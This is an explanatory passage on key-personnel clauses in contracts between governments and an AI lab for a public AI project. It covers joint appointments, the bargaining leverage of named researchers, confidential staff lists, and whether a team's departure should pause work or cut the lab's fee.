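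Federal employees generally may not accept outside pay for their government work, so an agency and an AI lab couldn't simply share a researcher's salary through a joint appointment. She could more easily hold a second post at a national laboratory run by a contractor, because she would not become a federal employee. If she later left the AI lab for a rival, she might keep the second post, provided the rival and the security officers agreed.

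Part-time appointments can also keep someone who no longer wants the full job. Kevin Rhodes led the government's procurement policy office when OMB (2026) announced the first proposed rules of the FAR overhaul in June. Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026) reported in October that officials had asked him to stay on in a limited role to help finish the overhaul. Such an arrangement suits a policy official better than a researcher leaving for a direct competitor, but it could work for a researcher who wants to retire or return to a university.

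### Bargaining power, poaching and blame

Naming people in a contract can give them more bargaining power over their employer. If one named researcher's resignation would stop a training run and leave $60 million of computing idle, that person can ask for a very large raise. Requiring a minimum team size of twelve instead reduces this problem, because no single departure triggers a pause while eighteen people remain. But once the team is down to twelve, any member can trigger the pause by leaving. The lab should therefore start recruiting when the team falls to fourteen or fifteen. Approved deputies would also make each threat to resign less convincing.

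A list of key people could also tell rivals whom to approach. The project can keep the list confidential, as Britain does with at least some contracts. Contracts Finder's *Schedule 29 (Key Personnel)* (2023) is a public copy of a key-personnel table, with the names and the minimum period in each role withheld to protect commercial interests. Secrecy won't hide a famous head of research, whom every rival can already identify. It helps more with an engineer who is little known outside the lab, although her colleagues may still tell recruiters about her.

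The lab's lawyers would object most to a strong trigger, because it could punish the lab for a resignation it did everything to prevent. They could object to Clause H-2070 on this ground if its fixed cut covers resignations. A pause is easier to defend, since the project has good reason not to start a billion-dollar run with a team it hasn't assessed, whoever is to blame for the departures. The contract can pause new work automatically but cut the fee only if the lab caused the departures.

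The fund industry has had a similar argument over whether to pay managers during a pause. A 2019 commentary on JD Supra objected that stopping the management fee, as ILPA's model agreement did, would make it harder to hire a replacement. Mayer Brown's *Analysis of the ILPA Model Fund Agreement* (2020) describes a milder term that bases the fee on the money already invested. A public project could similarly keep reimbursing salaries and recruitment costs while withholding the profit on new work.

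This only partly answers the objection. A pause would still idle the researchers who had stayed, and it might prompt some of them to leave too. The project could reduce that risk by letting work resume automatically after thirty days unless its members voted to extend the pause. About 5% of the funds in Goodwin's database have a term like this. The lab could then plan for a short interruption, and the governments would have to decide quickly whether they had a better team to turn to.
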